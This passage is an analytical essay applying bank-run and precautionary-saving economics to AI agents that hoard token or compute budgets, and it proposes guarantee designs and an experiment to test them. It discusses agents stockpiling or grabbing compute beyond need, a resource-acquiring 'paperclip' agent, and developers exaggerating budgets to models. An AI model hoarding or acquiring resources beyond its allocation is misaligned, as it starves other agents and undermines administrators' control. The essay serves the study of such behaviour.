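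Fernandes and Rigato could match the data by assuming present bias, which means giving extra weight to the present. Their present-biased households want to save for a job loss but keep putting it off, wrongly believing they will start soon. Because these households save less in response to risk, removing the risk reduces their saving by less. In the simulations, abolishing unemployment insurance raised total saving by more than 30% among standard savers and by about 15% among present-biased ones, with interest rates and taxes held constant.

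It isn't clear which group AI agents resemble. An agent that plans its token use carefully has no obvious reason to procrastinate and might respond to a guarantee as strongly as the standard model predicts. An agent that ignores its budget wouldn't respond at all. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* describes an agent of the second kind. The search agent that behaved almost identically with 30 and 100 tool calls stopped once it found a plausible answer, without checking how much of its budget remained. Guaranteeing that agent another 100 calls the next day would probably not change its behavior.

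### How a guarantee can stop a run

Guarantees have their largest effect when agents fear what other agents will do. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained why depositors may rush to withdraw their money from a healthy bank. A bank makes long-term loans but lets depositors withdraw at any time. If everyone withdraws at once, the bank has to end its loans early and take a loss, so depositors who expect a rush should try to withdraw first.

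*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example in which 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank's investments are worth $1 each if it sells them early and $2 if it waits. It offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share what is left. Twenty-five people turn out to need their money early, and the other 75 can wait.

| People who withdraw early | What each person who waits receives |
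|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56.25% of depositors (the tipping point) | $1.28 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

If the 75 expect only the 25 to withdraw, they wait and do well. If they expect more than 56 people to withdraw, they should withdraw too, and the bank fails. Either forecast comes true if everyone believes it. A run can start without any change in the bank's investments. A newspaper story could start one even if many depositors knew the story was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it.

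Deposit insurance guarantees depositors their money however many people withdraw, so waiting is the better choice whatever the others do, and no run starts. In Diamond and Dybvig's simplest case, where the bank knows how many people need their money early, the insurer never has to pay. When that number is uncertain, the insurance can still prevent runs, but the taxes that back it may have real costs.

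A bank can also prevent runs by refusing withdrawals after the first 25. This protects those who wait, but if 30 people turn out to need their money, five of them can't get it. An administrator who froze a shared pool of compute after a set number of withdrawals would face the same problem.

Agents could start a run on compute if they lent idle allocations to a long training job and could recall them at any time. Early recalls would ruin the job, so an agent that expected others to recall their shares would have reason to recall its own first. A rush does less damage if unused tokens sit in a pool and keep their value, because it only moves them from one agent to another.

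Such a promise is easy to keep when the feared shortage is not real. In the rationing example from the supply-chain literature, three of the four buyers over-ordered because they wrongly expected a shortage. A credible promise of 50 units each would have removed the reason to over-order, and the supplier had enough to keep it in full. With three buyers and only 120 units, the supplier could promise no more than 40 each, so a guarantee would still leave someone short.

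The promise also has to be binding and public. Diamond and Dybvig contrast deposit insurance with emergency lending by a central bank, which can choose whom to help. Depositors may run simply because they doubt the bank will choose to help, and Diamond and Dybvig say the US Federal Reserve misused this discretion in the 1930s by lending too little. Privately reassuring one agent is not enough either, because an agent that trusts its own guarantee may still expect a rush that ruins the shared job if it thinks the others don't trust theirs.

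The nearest test with language models is a simulated bank run in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026). A language model decided whether each depositor would withdraw or stay, and depositors could read each other's posts. In a scenario based on the US bank failures of March 2023, uninsured depositors withdrew at substantially higher rates than insured ones. More connections between depositors also made waves of withdrawals more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same.

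This fits the theory, but the model was playing human depositors and had no resources of its own at stake. It may also have been reproducing accounts of the 2023 bank runs from its training data, in which uninsured depositors withdrew their money.

### Designs for different kinds of pessimism

A developer can offer an agent several kinds of security, and each one answers a different fear.

| Design | The belief it addresses | Likely effect on reserves | Main risk |
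|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | "I will receive too little" | Lower | Ties up capacity |
| Carry-over of unspent budget | "I will lose what I save" | Higher | Idle stock |
| Top-ups on request | "The work may take more than I expect" | Lower | Overspending |
| Advance notice of cuts | "A cut could come at any moment" | Lower until a notice arrives | A rush after the notice |
| Saved progress | "An interruption will destroy my work" | Lower | The cost of saving |

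For the database agent, a trusted minimum of 500,000 tokens removes the whole 400,000-token gap caused by expecting too small an allocation, and a minimum of 300,000 removes half of it. Neither minimum helps an agent that overestimates the remaining work. A promise to supply more tokens if the work exceeds the budget would let that agent release its reserve, and the developer would have to provide them only if the high forecast proved right.

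Carry-over is a poor remedy for hoarding because it makes saving more attractive. The log-utility agent saved more than twice as much when its savings were safe as when it thought there was a 25% chance of losing them. Carry-over can still prevent waste, such as public agencies' year-end spending to use up their budgets. It is most useful alongside a guaranteed minimum, because the guarantee keeps the reserve small and carry-over removes the pressure to spend that reserve.

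Advance notice reduces hoarding because an agent that hears nothing can infer that no cut is coming. Suppose the log-utility agent always learns whether tomorrow's budget will be 20 or 100 before it spends anything today. It saves 40 if it hears of a cut and nothing if it doesn't, or 20 on average. Without notice, it saves 29 every time. Notice therefore removes an average of 9 units of precautionary saving, and the agent holds a reserve only when a cut is coming. But if the agent can still acquire compute after hearing of a cut, it will know exactly when to start grabbing it. An administrator could reduce this risk by freezing new requests when the notice goes out, or by giving each agent its reduced share in advance.

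Saving progress makes a shortage less harmful, though no less likely. If tomorrow's 500,000-token job has to restart after any interruption, the agent has reason to hold the full amount before it begins. If the software saves a usable copy of the work every 50,000 tokens, an interruption loses at most 50,000 tokens' worth. The agent can then start with far fewer tokens, and an administrator can take back its compute without doing much damage. Because unfinished work keeps some value, the agent also has less reason to risk everything on a single attempt. Saving only helps if the copy is good enough to resume from, and Devin's early notes to itself often weren't good enough.

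### Who pays when an agent overspends

János Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986) examines firms that expected someone else, usually the state, to cover their losses. The likelier a rescue seemed, the less the firms responded to prices and the less efficient they became. An agent with top-ups on request could behave the same way. If it puts the chance that the developer will cover an overrun at 80%, it will expect a 10,000-token search to use only 2,000 tokens of its own budget on average, so it will run searches that aren't worth the tokens they use.

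Top-ups have a serious problem because an agent that believes it can get more budget will release its reserve but also spend carelessly. Careless spending is also a more pressing problem today than hoarding. Agents usually underestimate how many tokens a task will take, and they often use the most on tasks they can't finish, so many of their top-up requests would be for those tasks.

A fixed minimum encourages waste much less than top-ups do, because the agent receives the same amount however much it spent the day before, and wasted tokens are not replaced. A developer who also wants to offer top-ups could review large requests or deduct points from the agent's score for them. The deduction has to be moderate, because a severe penalty for running over gives the agent a new reason to keep a large reserve, which the top-ups were supposed to prevent.

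Diamond and Dybvig make a similar distinction for banks. If a central bank always rescues troubled banks, the banks have a reason to take the same risks and fail together, because the rescue will cover them all. Deposit insurance can protect depositors and still punish managers. For AI agents, the equivalent might be to guarantee that the task gets finished, but hand it to a different agent if the first one wastes its budget.

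### The capacity behind the promise

Every guarantee commits capacity that someone else might use. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of needing 40 extra units. Fully backing every guarantee takes a reserve of 4,000 units. If the agents run short independently of each other, 680 units would cover all the claims about 99% of the time. But if a single outage cuts every agent's allocation at once, the developer needs the full 4,000 to keep its guarantees.

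Guaranteed capacity doesn't have to sit idle until its holder needs it. Other jobs can use it if the administrator can interrupt them. Alibaba did this when it lent out its departments' idle GPUs and took them back on demand. The borrowing jobs need to save their progress, or the guarantee just shifts the risk of losing work onto them.

Diamond and Dybvig argue that governments can insure deposits more cheaply than private companies because they can tax people after a run begins, while a private insurer has to hold reserves. A company that controls all the agents on its own cluster has a comparable power, since it can take compute from some and give it to others. That power weakens as more organizations become involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organization governs from shared environments with agreed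 rules and from open environments with no central authority. In an open environment, nobody could reassign other people's compute to honor a guarantee, so an agent would have good reason to doubt any guarantee that wasn't backed by reserves.

Guaranteeing a minimum for one agent also requires limiting the others. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, cites earlier research in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets set in their prompts. An administrator who guarantees 500,000 tokens to one agent therefore needs software, not just instructions, to stop the others from using them.

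Some agents might accumulate resources even with a budget guarantee. An agent that always benefits from more compute, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which endlessly rechecks its work, loses nothing by accepting a guarantee and continuing to acquire. Developers would still need to cap what such an agent can hold, but a guarantee would help identify it. If an agent clearly trusts the guarantee and keeps the same reserve, it probably did not build the reserve out of fear of a shortage.

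### Correcting the forecast instead

Telling the agent the truth about its odds may reduce hoarding as much as a guarantee does, without committing any capacity. The agent in the earlier example sees an even chance of receiving 20 or 100 units, when the real chance of receiving 20 is 10%. Convincing it of the real odds lowers its reserve from 29 units to 11. Guaranteeing it at least 60 units lowers the reserve to 12, but the developer must then find 40 more units whenever the agent would otherwise have received 20. Doing both lowers the reserve to 3.

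Correcting an agent's forecast can't help when the pessimistic forecast is already accurate. If a cut is likely, the agent has reason to save, and only more resources or a firmer commitment will change that. A correction also can't help when an agent correctly expects a rush, because the other agents' fear has made the forecast true. The agent that bought early at a 30% risk of closure also had an accurate forecast, but it didn't take into account how buying early would hurt others.

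Training can improve agents' forecasts of what they will need, but the evidence doesn't cover forecasts of what they will receive. Lin and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how well agents did their tasks and how well they judged budgets, so a developer can't rely on more capable models to solve the problem. Training against context anxiety in puzzles has changed how models reason about length, but this doesn't show that they would trust a promise about their future budget.

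More budget would not fix poor judgment about how to use it either. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gave models sets of problems with one shared budget. When the budget was fairly generous, four models failed most often by stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67% of their misses. These figures cover only problems that the budget could have covered, judging by how much budget the model used when given each problem separately. The models left solvable problems unfinished despite having enough budget, so a larger guarantee would not obviously have helped.

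Developers can also change an agent's forecast by exaggerating the resources it has. Cognition did this when it showed Sonnet 4.5 a context window much larger than the one it could use, and the model stopped rushing. But an agent that discovers one exaggeration may learn to discount what developers tell it, which could make many honest promises less effective. In the saving example, the reserve under a floor nearly doubles, from 12 to 23, when trust falls from 100% to 50%.

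Agents may learn that they are being given an exaggerated budget, even though many start each session with no memory of the last. Companies publish their methods, and later models may train on the accounts. An agent can also discover the truth during its work by hitting a limit that it believed was far away. Where a true statement would do, such as telling the agent that the software will summarize its history before the context window fills, exaggerating adds little benefit and a lot of risk.

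### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether guarantees reduce hoarding, an experimenter has to vary the forecast and the guarantee separately. The experimenter can do this by extending the stockpiling test outlined for the database job, in which some agents see a rumor of a cut. In the extended test, each agent could also request more tokens, and the two other agents sharing its pool would have real work to do.

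All the agents see the records of 500,000 tokens arriving each morning, and half also see the rumor that only 100,000 will arrive tomorrow. Within each half, some receive a binding promise of 500,000 and others receive none. The same 500,000 tokens arrive in every case, so the agents' stocks and needs never differ. If pessimism causes hoarding and the agents believe what they read, their reserves after today's work should look like this:

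| | No guarantee | Guarantee of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0 | 0 |
| Records and rumor | Up to 400,000 | 0 |

An agent that saves out of habit or wants resources for their own sake would keep a similar reserve in all four groups. An agent that never thinks about its budget might also keep everything by default, like the agents in the simulated town that barely touched their cash grants. The experimenter can identify such agents by reversing the default for half the runs, so that unspent tokens return to the pool unless the agent chooses to keep them.

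The group that receives a guarantee but hears no rumor is important because the guarantee itself might make an agent suspicious. Nobody needs to guarantee a supply that is certain to arrive. If this group holds larger reserves than agents that saw only the records, the guarantee has created some fear of a shortage.

Two more groups would see the rumor. One would receive a promise from an administrator who, according to the group's records, has kept such promises only half the time. An agent in this group might keep the full 400,000, because it would still be 400,000 short if the promise were broken. The other group would receive a truthful correction, such as the signed allocation for tomorrow, instead of a promise. Comparing this group with the guarantee group would show whether information alone is enough to reduce hoarding.

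Before the main runs, the experimenter should have agents do tomorrow's work many times without a shared pool, as *R^3-Bench* did with its problems. Token use can vary severalfold between attempts at the same task, so an agent that keeps some margin isn't necessarily hoarding. For example, if 95% of the trial runs finish within 600,000 tokens, a margin of 100,000 is reasonable and only tokens above it count as excess. The messages should also be the same length in every group, because extra text alone can shorten a model's reasoning.

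The experimenter would then record four results for each run:

- **Excess reserve:** tokens held overnight beyond the reasonable amount, and how long the agent kept them.
- **Acquisition:** tokens requested from the pool beyond what the remaining work needed.
- **Task quality:** whether the database works, how many faults it has and how much testing the agent skipped.
- **Harm to others:** work that the other two agents could not finish and would have finished with the excess tokens.

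The experiment needs to measure task quality as well as reserves, because a guarantee could reduce reserves by making the agent wasteful. An agent that spends 400,000 tokens on pointless searches leaves the other agents as short as if it had hoarded those tokens. The experimenter also needs to ask the agent how much budget it expects to receive tomorrow, but only in half the runs, in case the question itself prompts it to save.

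The rumor is misleading by design, and models that learn about such experiments may start to distrust budget messages. A second version could avoid this with honest lotteries. The experimenter would tell some agents that they have a 10% chance of receiving 100,000 tokens and others that they have a 50% chance, then draw the allocations with those odds. This version can't detect unwarranted pessimism, because every forecast is accurate, but it measures how strongly reserves respond to a forecast the agent has good reason to believe. If reserves vary by about 200,000 tokens from run to run, roughly 64 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 100,000.
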